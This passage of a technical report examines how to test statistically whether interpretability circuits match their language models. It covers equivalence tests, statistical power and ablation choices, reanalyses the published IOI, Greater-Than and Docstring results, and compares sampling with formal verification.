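The same mistake would be worse with a circuit. Three runs with the same prompts and replacement values give identical scores, so the standard error is zero and the circuit passes the equivalence test at any margin larger than the observed gap.

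### Prompts that the search has not used

A circuit search tends to keep edges that happen to improve the match on its own prompts, so the circuit will usually match the model better on those prompts than on others. Choosing among finished circuits has the same effect. Suppose 20 candidates have the same true gap, each measured with a standard error of 0.10 logits. If their errors are independent, the candidate that scores best will appear about 0.19 logits better than it is. Errors on shared prompts are correlated, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Researchers should therefore settle the circuit, its size and the ablation before running the equivalence test on fresh prompts.

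A claim that goes beyond the templates used in the search must also be tested on new templates, and both name orders of a sentence should be on the same side of the split. With only 15 templates, few can be held out, so the interval is wide. If five are held out, with 100 prompts from each and ρ still at 0.1, the 90% interval extends 0.31 logits either side of the average, so at the 10% margin a circuit can pass only if its average gap is below about 0.04 logits. Testing each template in turn with a circuit found on the other 14 uses all the data, but it produces 15 different circuits, so it evaluates the search method rather than any single circuit. Writing more templates is usually better.

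### Claims over several tasks

A claim that a circuit or a search method matches the model on each of several tasks needs no correction for multiple testing, but it needs more prompts per task. With 80% power on each of four tasks and separate prompts for each, the chance that all four pass is 0.8⁴, or 41%. For an 80% chance that all four pass, each test needs about 95% power. At the 10% margin, with a true gap of zero on every task, that takes 101 prompts per task instead of 68.

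A researcher could apply the same approach to templates by requiring the circuit to pass separately on each of the 15. If the true gap were zero on each template and σ were 1.0, this would take about 132 prompts per template, or nearly 2,000 in all. Passing on every template is a stronger claim than equivalence on average, because gaps on different templates cannot cancel out.

### Testing in stages

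Prompts are easy to add, so a researcher may prefer to add them in batches and stop when there are enough. But running TOST after every batch and stopping the first time it passes makes a false finding of equivalence too likely. With five equal batches and a true gap exactly at the margin, the chance can reach about 13%. Using a threshold of 0.01 for each of the five tests keeps that chance at or below 5%.

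Another option is to stop adding prompts once the interval is narrow enough, wherever its centre lies. For example, the researcher could continue until the 90% interval extends no more than half the margin on either side of its centre, and only then run TOST. At the 10% margin, this takes about 86 independent prompts if σ is 1.0, and a circuit with no true gap then has about a 90% chance of passing. If the prompts come from templates, the researcher should calculate the interval from the template averages and add new templates, not just new prompts.

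Stopping once the interval is narrow enough does little harm when d is normally distributed, because the spread of a sample then carries no information about whether its average is too high or too low. It is riskier when a circuit usually matches the model but occasionally differs from it by a lot. An early batch with no large differences will have a small average gap and a narrow interval, so the researcher may stop too soon. Setting a minimum number of prompts in advance reduces this risk.

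E-values, the measures of evidence that Koobs and Koning use for data-dependent margins, let a researcher test equivalence without planning how many batches of prompts to collect. The researcher fixes the margin, calculates an e-value for each new independent batch and multiplies it by the earlier ones. If the researcher declares equivalence only once the product reaches 20, the chance of a false equivalence is at most 5%, even if they check after every batch.

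## What low power implies for published equivalence claims

How much a pass should raise our confidence in a circuit depends on how often bad circuits pass the same test. Suppose that 20% of candidate circuits are equivalent to their models and outscore them on exactly half of all prompts. Suppose also that the other 80% outscore their models on only 24% of prompts, the share that Shi and colleagues measured for the IOI circuit. Of 1,000 candidates, 200 are then equivalent and 800 are not.

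On 20 prompts, the tolerant difference test passes nearly all of the 200 good circuits and 74% of the bad ones, or about 590. The probability that a circuit which passed is equivalent is

200 / (200 + 590) = 25%

An equivalence test with 80% power and a 5% rate of false equivalence passes 160 good circuits and 40 bad ones:

160 / (160 + 40) = 80%

The starting share of 20% is a guess, and a different guess changes both answers.

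| Probability of equivalence before the test | After passing the tolerant difference test (20 prompts) | After passing the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7% | 46% |
| 20% | 25% | 80% |
| 50% | 57% | 94% |
| 80% | 84% | 98% |

Passing the first test multiplies the odds that a circuit matches the full model by about 1.3, and passing the second multiplies them by 16. Someone who initially gives the circuit a 5% chance of matching should still doubt it after it passes the equivalence test once. A second pass on fresh, independent prompts would raise their estimate to 93%.

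The 80% figure is cautious because a 5% rate of false equivalence applies to circuits right at the margin. A circuit that wins on only 24% of prompts would almost never pass.

With more prompts, the tolerant difference test can also provide good evidence. On 100 prompts it passes only 4% of the bad circuits, so a pass raises the probability that a circuit matches the full model from 20% to 86%. But this result assumes the bad circuits are very bad. If they win on 35% of prompts, which is still outside the tolerated range of 40% to 60%, about 77% of them pass and the probability rises only to 25%. The equivalence test's 5% limit on false passes holds for every circuit outside the margin, so readers don't need to guess how bad the circuits are.

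### Three verdicts

Once a researcher has chosen a margin, the 90% interval for the gap between circuit and model leads to one of three verdicts:

- *Shown equivalent within the margin*: the whole interval is inside it.
- *Shown different*: the whole interval is outside it, on one side.
- *Undecided*: the interval crosses an edge of the margin.

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends the same check with a 95% interval. Using this interval halves the permitted rate of false equivalence to 2.5% and leaves more results undecided.

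Few circuit papers print an interval, but readers can sometimes work one out from the published numbers.

### The Docstring circuit: 58% against 56%

*A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer* (Heimersheim and Janiak, 2023) reports that the Docstring circuit predicts the right argument name 58% of the time and the full model 56%, which seems like an almost perfect match. The paper's experiments used a batch of 50 prompts. If this comparison did too, the circuit was right on 29 prompts and the model on 28.

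The interval depends on how many prompts only one of the two got right, which the post does not report. The two totals allow any odd number from 1 to 43.

| Prompts on which only one is right | 90% interval for circuit minus model (points) | Smallest supported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the fewest possible) | −1 to +5 | 5 points |
| 25 (roughly what unrelated successes would give) | −15 to +19 | 19 points |
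| 43 (the most possible) | −20 to +24 | 24 points |

The interval in the first row is too narrow because it depends on a single prompt. An exact binomial calculation gives a margin of about 9 points, so the result is inconclusive at a margin of 5 points. If the successes are unrelated and the true gap is zero, it would take about 1,700 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence at the 5-point margin.

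The 58% also belongs to an enlarged circuit. The eight heads that Heimersheim and Janiak identified by tracing information through the model scored 42%, where guessing would score 17%. Adding one more head raised the score to 48%, and adding another two raised it to 58%. Heimersheim and Janiak chose the three extra heads because adding them improved the score. If they measured that improvement on the same 50 prompts, some of it is probably luck.

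Heimersheim and Janiak do not claim equivalence. They write that the circuit recovers at most half of the model's performance, a more modest claim than the comparison of 58% with 56% suggests.

Even equal accuracy would not show that the circuit and the model give the same answers. Geng and colleagues ran a 24-edge version of the Docstring circuit on 100 test prompts, with three donors for each, and it gave the model's answer only 34.00% of the time. That result would be very unlikely if the true rate of disagreement were below one half. By this measure, it shows that the circuit differs from the model at any reasonable margin.

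### The Greater-Than circuit: 89.5% recovered

The original Greater-Than experiment used far more data. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, ran GPT-2 small on 10,000 sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The score for a sentence is the probability the model gives to valid end years minus the probability it gives to invalid ones. The model averaged 81.7%, with a standard deviation of 19.3%, and the circuit averaged 72.7%.

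The paper reports this as 89.5% of the original. The printed averages give 89.0%, and rounding cannot explain the difference, though half a percentage point hardly matters here.

The paper gives no standard deviation for the paired gap, but the range of possible scores limits how large it can be. Each score must lie between −1 and 1, so circuit scores averaging 0.727 can have a standard deviation of at most 0.69. The standard deviation of a difference is never more than the sum of the two separate standard deviations, so for d it is at most 0.69 + 0.19, or 0.88. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error is then at most 0.9 points, and the 90% interval for the gap is at its widest from −10.4 to −7.6 points.

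The circuit is thus equivalent to the model within 10.4 points, or about 13% of the model's score, and is shown to differ from it by more than 5%. The published numbers are narrowly insufficient to settle whether the difference also exceeds 10%. It would be shown to do so unless the standard deviation of d were above roughly 0.5, which seems unlikely.

This conclusion covers only one score and one sentence pattern. Hanna, Liu and Variengien also measured how sharply the probability jumps at the start year, and the circuit averaged 8% compared with the model's 6%. The circuit's average is a third higher than the model's, so it fails any equivalence test with a relative margin of 10% or 20%.

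They then tried three other kinds of prompt and ran the model with everything outside the circuit ablated:

| Prompt | Share of performance recovered |
|---|---|
| The original sentence | 89.5% |
| An event that started in one year and ended in another | 98.8% |
| A price range for a luxury good | 88.9% |
| An increasing list of years | 67.8% |

If these were four random draws from all greater-than prompts, the 90% interval for the average share would run from about 71% to 102%. This is only a rough guide, because they are not random draws and the shares may not be strictly comparable. But it suggests that a claim about greater-than prompts in general is still undecided, despite the 10,000 sentences. For the list of years, the model also used one more MLP and two more attention heads, and adding them to the circuit raised the recovered share to 90.3%.

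### Removing edges with little loss

Shi and colleagues make a different sort of equivalence claim, which compares a circuit with a smaller version of itself. They report that removing about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit, or about 50% of those in the Greater-Than circuit, leaves the circuit about as faithful as before.

Their evidence is a set of curves showing faithfulness as the circuit shrinks. They ranked the edges by how much the circuit's score changed when they removed each one, then removed the least important first. The percentages are approximate readings of where the curves stop being flat. The paper gives no margin that defines "the same faithfulness" and no interval, so nobody can calculate the smallest supported margin from it.

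The sample size allows a partial answer. If Shi and colleagues used 50 prompts for IOI, as in the configuration they adopted, even an observed change of exactly zero could not establish equivalence within a margin smaller than about a quarter of the change's standard deviation across prompts. For Greater-Than, with 100 prompts, the limit is about a sixth. Converting these limits to absolute margins requires the standard deviation, which is missing.

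More prompts would not fix two other problems. First, if the same prompts were used to rank the edges and produce the curve, the curve will look flatter than it would on fresh prompts. Second, two circuits can be equally faithful but behave differently. Shi and colleagues measure faithfulness as a squared distance from the model's score, so a circuit that scores 0.87 logits too low on every prompt gets the same value as one that scores 0.87 too high on every prompt. Showing that the edges are dispensable would require comparing the outputs of the larger and smaller circuits on each prompt.

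The choice of edges matters a lot. Geng and colleagues took an IOI circuit with 963 edges and swapped 193 of them, or 20%, for randomly chosen edges from outside it. Agreement with the model's answers fell from 99.00% to an average of 66.16%. This is compatible with the result of Shi and colleagues, who removed the least important edges and added nothing. But their claim that 20% of the edges can be removed is about one particular set of edges, and depends on having ranked them correctly.

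### The IOI circuit: 99.00% agreement

In an October 2026 paper mainly about scores that rank circuits wrongly, Geng and colleagues ran the unedited IOI circuit on 100 test prompts with three donors each. The circuit gave the model's answer on 297 of the 300 runs, or 99.00%. This looks like the best published evidence that a circuit matches its model.

They report no interval with this figure, and the 300 observations are not independent because the extra donors reuse the same 100 prompts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) handles a similar problem by treating the prompt as the unit of analysis, even though the model answered some questions 50 times each. For the IOI circuit, the 95% upper bound depends on how the three disagreements are spread across the prompts.

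| Where the three disagreements fell | What the bound limits | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| All on one prompt | Share of runs that disagree | 4.7% |
| On three prompts, treating all runs as independent | Share of runs that disagree | 2.6% |
| On three prompts | Share of prompts where at least one of three donors changes the answer | 7.6% |

The cautious reading is that the circuit and the model disagree on less than 5% of runs. This establishes equivalence at a margin of 5% but leaves it undecided at 2%. If the true disagreement rate is 1%, a test would need roughly 1,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of showing that the rate is below 2%.

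These bounds assume that the prompts are independent draws from the population the claim is about. All 100 followed one template with the names in a fixed order, so they represent only a narrow population. Zhang and colleagues used resample ablation on a broader set of prompts and found only about 91% agreement, well outside the 5% margin. The two papers used different prompts and probably isolated the circuit differently, so both figures could be right.

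Agreement is also easy to achieve on this task because GPT-2 small rarely picks the wrong name. A rule that always gives the right name would agree with the model about 99.1% of the time while reproducing none of its mistakes. A score of 99.00% on 100 prompts can't distinguish the circuit from that rule.

Geng and colleagues also report that, for the Greater-Than circuit, the predicted year is later than the start year in 99.67% of runs. This measures success at the task, so it is not direct evidence of whether the circuit matches the model.

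The verdicts on all these claims depend on the margin:

| Claim | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring circuit is as accurate as its model | 5 points | Undecided |
| Docstring circuit gives its model's answers | 5% disagreement | Shown different |
| Greater-Than circuit has the model's average score | 5% of the score | Shown different |
| The same | 15% of the score | Shown equivalent |
| IOI circuit gives the model's answers (one template) | 5% disagreement | Shown equivalent |
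| The same | 2% disagreement | Undecided |
| Circuits keep their faithfulness without 20% or 50% of their edges | None stated | Undecided |

The two "shown equivalent" verdicts use margins chosen in this report after the results were known. They show what the data can support, but they are weaker evidence than a test with a margin fixed in advance.

### No true equivalence test of a circuit so far

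No published circuit paper appears to have run a true equivalence test against the full model. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems for statisticians, notes that researchers have no agreed way to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. It lists hypothesis tests for validating circuits among the methods statisticians could still develop.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) may be the paper closest to circuit evaluation. It adds measures of uncertainty that stay valid while a researcher keeps collecting data and revising hypotheses, and presents them as a complement to the tests by Shi and colleagues.

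Other interpretability papers from 2026 do use equivalence tests, but to compare other things:

- *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) applies TOST to two kinds of probe, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations. It compares a simple linear probe with a more flexible one across ten networks, with a margin of ±0.03 on a correlation. With only ten networks, the test can be passed only if the difference has a standard deviation below about 0.05.
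- Ferrara, in the study of whether models notice changes to their own computation, reports the tightest margin the data support instead of choosing one.
- *PRISM* (2026) tests five effects of interventions on the activations of models that call software tools. All five intervals lie within ±7 percentage points. A reviewer suggested that margin after the main results were known, and the paper accordingly labels the analysis exploratory.

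Ternovtsii and Bilak tested pairs of whole networks. All ten pairs passed at their chosen margin of 0.03, but only five did at 0.02.

Some papers also still treat a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* states that a measure of how completely circuits account for a behaviour does not vary with how common the tokens are, and gives p > 0.40 as the evidence. The conclusion is sound, but the paper's accuracy figures support it much better than the p-value does. Ablating the circuit left an accuracy of exactly zero in 69 of 75 cases and 0.44% in the other six, so there was almost no variation to find.

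### Low power does not make a claim false

An undecided verdict means there is too little evidence to tell whether the circuit matches the model. The Docstring circuit's accuracy may be within a percentage point of its model's, but results on 50 prompts would look much the same if it weren't.

Failing a low-power test is also only weak evidence against equivalence. On 100 prompts, the reversed sign test passes only 24% of circuits whose true share of wins is one half. Of the 1,000 candidates, 152 of the 200 good circuits would fail, along with practically all 800 bad ones. A circuit that fails still has a 16% chance of being equivalent, compared with 20% before the test. With 75 prompts or fewer, every circuit fails and the probability stays at 20%. Failing a test with 80% power and a 5% rate of false equivalence would lower the probability to 5%.

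Published equivalence claims based on small samples need testing, but the small samples alone are not a reason to reject the circuits. For most of these claims, testing would take little compute. The generator for the Greater-Than task combines 120 nouns with 768 years to give 92,160 different sentences. The Docstring prompts consist of randomly generated arguments. According to Shi and colleagues, their software can evaluate hundreds of circuits in a few minutes on a single graphics card. Evaluating one circuit on a few hundred times as many prompts should take about as long.

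Small samples make more sense during a search. *MechRL* generates twenty pairs of prompts for each behaviour, and its program reruns the circuit after every cut, so using thousands of prompts would be slow. But twenty prompts are too few for a final claim, since even agreement on all of them is compatible with a disagreement rate of 14%. Once the search is over, the researcher has only one circuit to evaluate and can run it on thousands of fresh prompts.

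Testing more prompts can be difficult or expensive. New sentence patterns take human effort to write, large models cost more to run, and some behaviours appear only in text that researchers have to find and filter. In those cases, researchers may have to leave the question of equivalence undecided.

Sometimes the data needed to test equivalence already exist, but the paper doesn't report a necessary statistic. For the Greater-Than circuit, a single standard deviation would probably be enough to determine whether the circuit matches the full model within the 10% margin. For the Docstring circuit, readers could calculate a single margin instead of a range if they knew on how many prompts either the circuit or the model, but not both, was right. If researchers published the circuit's and the model's scores on every prompt, readers could calculate both statistics and test equivalence at whatever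 margin they need.

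## What a passed test leaves open, and when proof can replace sampling

When a circuit passes an equivalence test on thousands of fresh prompts, at a margin the researcher fixed in advance, the result still covers only one score, one population of prompts and one method of ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that circuits found on one version of a task often fail on another. Changing the ablation method can matter just as much.

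### The ablation is part of the claim

Miller and colleagues list six decisions behind any ablation experiment, including whether to replace whole components or single edges, what to replace them with, and which token positions to ablate. They compared seven published studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

These choices can determine whether a circuit scores below or above the full model. Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by ablating whole heads, so some edges outside the circuit stayed in place. With mean ablation at the token positions the circuit specifies, the circuit got 87% of the model's score. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges at the same positions, the median score was well over 100%. The same circuit could therefore fail an equivalence test by scoring too low in one set-up and too high in the other.

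Whether a circuit passes also depends on the values that replace the ablated activations. With enough prompts, the IOI circuit that Zhang and colleagues measured would pass at a 10% margin under mean ablation (a normalised faithfulness of 0.956) but fail under resample ablation (0.644).

A more extreme case is a circuit in the language model Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports a famous athlete plays. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and ablating the whole model with averages gives about the same accuracy. Under resample ablation, the circuit's accuracy is 0%, because the donor prompt always names an athlete from a different sport and the replacement signals push the model towards a wrong answer. The researchers wanted to locate where recall happens, so this result doesn't refute their work, but it would refute a claim of equivalence.

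Miller and colleagues argue that no single ablation is the right one, using the Tracr model that computes the proportion of tokens that are the letter x. One of its edges carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Resample ablation leaves that information intact and zero ablation destroys it, so the circuit needs the edge only under zero ablation. Earlier work had scored three search methods against the zero-ablation circuit, although the methods used or approximated resample ablation, and all three seemed to fall short. After Miller and colleagues matched the ablations and made all three methods work on edges, each recovered the circuit perfectly.

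They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. A researcher who has no reason to prefer one ablation can run the equivalence test under several and require the circuit to pass them all. But for IOI this would be too strict if the claim is only about choosing between the names, since under zero ablation the circuit must also predict that a name comes next.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

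Even with the ablation fixed, a faithfulness score can favor the wrong circuit. Geng and colleagues compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components, so neither had an advantage in size. For each circuit they measured two things:

- F, its faithfulness on 100 validation prompts, which is the KL divergence from the model's output with the sign reversed, so that higher is better.
- Q, how often it gives the model's answer on 100 other prompts under resample ablation. (For the Greater-Than task, Q is how often the predicted year is late enough.)

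Call the circuit with the higher Q the better one, B, and the other W. The score *misranks* the pair if

Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

Geng and colleagues ran four search methods on four language-model tasks and compared the circuits each method produced. The methods were ACDC, EAP-IG, EAP (a simpler relative of EAP-IG) and Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep by optimization. The table gives the share of circuit pairs that were misranked and, in brackets, the average loss in Q from choosing the higher-scoring circuit in those pairs.

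| Search method | F under resample ablation | F under zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% (1.82 points) | 44.1% (4.07 points) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10 points) | 37.6% (1.44 points) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87 points) | 39.9% (1.40 points) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96 points) | 42.9% (11.75 points) |

A score unrelated to Q would misrank about half the pairs, so faithfulness under resample ablation is informative. The losses in that column are small. One point of Q is three runs out of 300. Two equally good circuits could easily differ by that much on 100 prompts, so some of these misrankings are probably noise. Others may occur because KL divergence and agreement measure different things.

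Neither explanation fits the worst results under zero ablation. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues made circuits by replacing some of the Greater-Than circuit's edges with edges from outside it. Under zero ablation, the score misranked 53.4% of pairs, about as many as random choice would, with an average loss of 25.52 points.

They attribute much of the problem to *context distortion*, which occurs when ablation changes the signals a circuit's components receive. A circuit may score well because it copes with the replacements, even if it reproduces the model's behaviour less well. To test this, they took 100 pairs that the score misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the full model's own signals outside the circuits. For each pair they tried up to 50 random selections, and counted a success only if the same selection corrected the ranking on both sets. This worked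 for 96 of the 100 pairs, and for 60 pairs it was enough to restore about 5% of the eligible groups of connections.

The experiment is good evidence that context distortion contributes to misranking, but 96% is not an estimate for misranked pairs in general, because the researchers selected persistent cases with a loss of at least half a point. Allowing fifty attempts also makes a reversal easier to find. The figure would be easier to interpret alongside the rate at which the same search overturns correct rankings.

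Misranking doesn't change an equivalence test's 5% error rate, because the test concerns only the distance between circuit and model under the chosen ablation. But people can still draw the wrong conclusion from a pass. If the wrong circuit is closer to the model on that measure than the right one, any margin wide enough for the right circuit to pass is also wide enough for the wrong one, and more data won't help.

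This can happen in practice. Geng and colleagues also used InterpBench, a set of small transformers built to contain known circuits. In one of these models, the true circuit gives the model's answer 99.89% of the time. Under zero ablation, an altered circuit scored better than the true one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those altered circuits gave the model's answer only about 39% of the time on average.

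A researcher who cares about the model's answers should therefore test agreement directly instead of using KL divergence as a proxy. The distortion remains, since Q also comes from ablated runs. Restoring the model's signals doesn't solve this in general either, because they may give the circuit information it could not have computed by itself. Geng and colleagues leave open how to isolate a circuit without distorting its context.

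### Same outputs, different mechanisms

Researchers usually want a circuit to show *how* the model does a task, and matching outputs can't establish that. If two circuits' average scores are each within δ of the model's, those scores are within 2δ of each other, but the circuits may have no components in common.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such cases in networks small enough to search completely. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit in it and found 85 that gave the right answer on all the validation data. When they tried to read each circuit as a series of logic gates, they found an average of 535.8 consistent readings per circuit. As they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of such readings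 per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

These counts probably overstate the problem. The criterion compares only answers, so a test on the size of the outputs would separate some of the 85 circuits, and some may be smaller circuits with extra parts that don't change the answers. Networks trained on several logic gates at once also had fewer explanations, up to about four gates, so the problem may be less severe in large models, which have to fit many tasks into the same components. Still, preferring the simplest circuit left more than one candidate, and a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s had the same problem, with 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

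For language models, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. Each edge adds something to the output, and there are so many possible sets of edges that some very different sets must add up to nearly the same output. If the model prefers its answer by a large enough margin, those sets give the same answer. This is an existence result, so it leaves open how often a search would find such circuits.

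*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a position paper, gives a small example. An input X is 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Under zero ablation, the circuit containing only A and the circuit containing only B each match the model on every input. No smaller circuit does, and A and B play the same role in the model, so neither size nor score is a reason to prefer one circuit over the other.

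An intervention can distinguish them. If we set A to 1 while X is 0, the full model outputs 1, but the circuit containing only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both components matches the model under all such changes. This suggests a stronger equivalence test, in which each observation is a prompt plus a change made to both the circuit and the model. Wang and colleagues did something similar when they knocked out the same heads in both. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which changes would expose a missing pathway.

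A circuit can also match the model but reveal little that is specific to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits across tasks in models from three families and found that, at the level of heads and MLPs, circuits for different tasks consist largely of the same MLPs. Ablating the components that recur within a task did more damage than ablating an equally large random set, so the circuits would compare favorably with that control. Circuits made of individual neurons differed more between tasks, but they also varied between examples.

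### Comparing with a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond, because the researchers ran many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same weakness, since several of its methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights. It proposes testing each finding against an explicit alternative, such as the same network with randomized weights.

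For a circuit, a researcher would run the whole search on B randomized networks and record how well each resulting circuit matches its own network. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomized networks that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Shi and colleagues compared a circuit with random subgraphs of the same model, which tests whether the circuit's particular edges matter, whereas randomizing the network tests whether the search would have found an equally impressive circuit even if there were no real one to find.

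The paper's probe results show how the comparison can change a conclusion. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomized copies of the model. Training may still have added something, and the later layers did show an upward trend. For grammatical categories, only probes on the middle layers beat those on the randomized copies.

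A randomized GPT-2 small would give nearly equal logits to "Mary" and "John", so almost any subgraph would reproduce its logit difference to within a small fraction of a logit. A good circuit in the trained model could therefore have a larger error in logits than a meaningless circuit in the randomized one. Randomizing only some layers, or using a partly trained version of the model, may give a fairer comparison. Each comparison tests something different, so a paper should state which one it used.

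### Checking every input

Sampling error disappears if a task has few enough inputs to test them all. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a toy network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ each copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ each compute the XOR of the inputs, and v₆ is always 0. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of components are 1, which makes its output equal to x₂.

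| x₁ | x₂ | Full model | Circuit with v₁ only | Circuit with v₂ and v₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four runs prove that both circuits match the model exactly, so p-values and statistical power don't apply. But the two circuits share no components, so even a complete check of outputs can't identify the mechanism.

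Some language tasks are small enough for this. The Greater-Than generator produces 92,160 sentences, and a researcher could run the circuit and the model on all of them with one fixed set of average activations. This would give the exact average and the exact worst case of d for that generator and those replacement values, but it would not show how the circuit handles other sentences. If the replacement values came from donor sentences instead, and any sentence could be the donor for any other, there would be about 8.5 billion combinations to run.

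*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated logic solvers to check claims about small transformers over a declared set of inputs, such as whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program, or whether each edge is necessary under a stated ablation. When a circuit is too hard to encode, the solver checks an external explanation of it instead, and the proof applies to the circuit only to the extent that the explanation matches it.

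### Proof over infinitely many inputs

Nobody can try every input when the inputs are images whose pixels vary continuously. Hadad and colleagues instead prove two kinds of bound using neural network verification, a set of methods for proving that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a region.

The *input guarantee* starts from a few images and covers every image whose pixels differ from one of theirs by at most ε. For all of these, with the ablated components fixed at zero, the circuit's output must be within δ of the model's:

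|circuit(z) − model(z)| ≤ δ for every image z in the region

The *patching guarantee* holds the input image fixed and varies the replacement values. The circuit must stay within δ of the model whichever image in the region supplies those values. This addresses part of the ablation problem, since the guarantee covers a range of replacements but not every kind of ablation.

To check the input guarantee, Hadad and colleagues join the full model and a copy of the circuit into one network that feeds the same image to both. They use a verifier, α,β-CROWN, to determine whether any image in the region could push the two outputs more than δ apart. The verifier calculates limits on the outputs and splits the problem into smaller cases where those limits are too loose. It can prove that no such image exists, show that one does, or run out of time. Running out of time proves nothing, so the burden of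 proof is on the claim that the circuit matches the model, as in an equivalence test. For the patching guarantee, the model and the circuit receive separate images, and the model's activations replace those outside the circuit.

They also want circuits without unnecessary parts, and distinguish four levels of *minimality*. The toy network has an example of each.

| Level | Requirement | Example |
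|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the match | v₁ to v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂ and v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂ and v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit matches | v₁ |

The third row is stricter than the second because v₂ and v₃ cancel each other out. Removing either one alone breaks the match, but removing both does not.

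The main search starts with the full model and removes one component at a time, as long as the verifier can still prove the bound. This search is certain to end in a subset-minimal circuit only if adding components to a matching circuit never breaks the match. The toy network violates this condition, since v₁ matches by itself but v₁ and v₂ together do not. GPT-2 small probably violates it too under ordinary faithfulness scores, because adding a head that lowers the correct name's logit can break a match. Hadad and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the search requires both guarantees at once, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activations from the patching region also belongs to it.

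To find out how small a circuit could be, they look for groups of components whose removal breaks the match even when the rest of the model is intact. Every matching circuit must contain at least one component from each group, which sets a minimum size. Some of the circuits they found reach this minimum, so no smaller circuit could satisfy the same guarantees, though a different circuit of the same size might.

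### Proof compared with sampling

The experiments used four small vision networks. They classify handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), or help steer a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet). The table compares circuits from a search that checked only the original images with circuits from a search that proved the input guarantee at every step. Sizes are averages.

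| Network | Components | Size, checked on images | Share that hold across the region | Size, proved | Time for proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits hold across the region, as they must, and they are only slightly larger. The other search took less than half a second on average. Between 33% and 63% of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation met the patching guarantee.

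Statistical tests of circuits may still be reliable despite these results. Each search checked only three images, and a circuit fails if the gap exceeds δ anywhere in the region, even at a single point that random sampling would almost never hit. An equivalence test on thousands of images could correctly show that the same circuit has a small average gap. Sampling can bound how often large gaps occur, but ruling them out requires a proof or a complete check.

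### What a proof still takes as given

A verifier needs a value for δ, just as TOST does. Hadad and colleagues used 2 logits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for GTSRB, measured on the logit of the correct class. A change of 2 logits multiplies or divides the odds of that class against any unchanged class by 7.4, so a circuit could pass verification and still predict a different class from the full model. The margin for TaxiNet, 0.92, is better justified because it equals the model's typical error.

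The size of the proved circuit depends on both the margin and the score. On MNIST, the average circuit shrank from 22.0 of the network's 31 components at δ = 0.5 to 15.8 at δ = 2 and 12.3 at δ = 3. The average circuit had 28.1 components when the proof had to limit the change in every logit to 4, and 12.0 when the proof had to preserve only half of the winning class's lead over the runner-up.

Researchers also choose how large an input region the proof covers. Allowing MNIST pixels to vary by 0.05 instead of 0.01 raised the average circuit size to 28.8 components, almost the entire network. Each circuit's guarantee holds only for inputs close to three images, so the proof doesn't cover handwritten digits in general.

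Proof and sampling could be combined. A researcher could fix one circuit, draw 299 new images at random, and use the verifier to try to prove that the bound holds under small changes to each image. If the verifier succeeded on all 299, the researcher could conclude with 95% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 1% of images from the same source, including those nobody tested.

Size is the main obstacle to using this approach on language models. Exact verification is NP-hard even for networks built from simple piecewise-linear functions, so no known method is fast in every case. Hadad and colleagues limited the main part of each query to 45 seconds. Even on these small networks, between 1% and 5% of the final checks on the unproved circuits ran out of time. At 45 seconds per edge, one pass through GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges would take 17 days, and queries about a network that large would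 be far harder.

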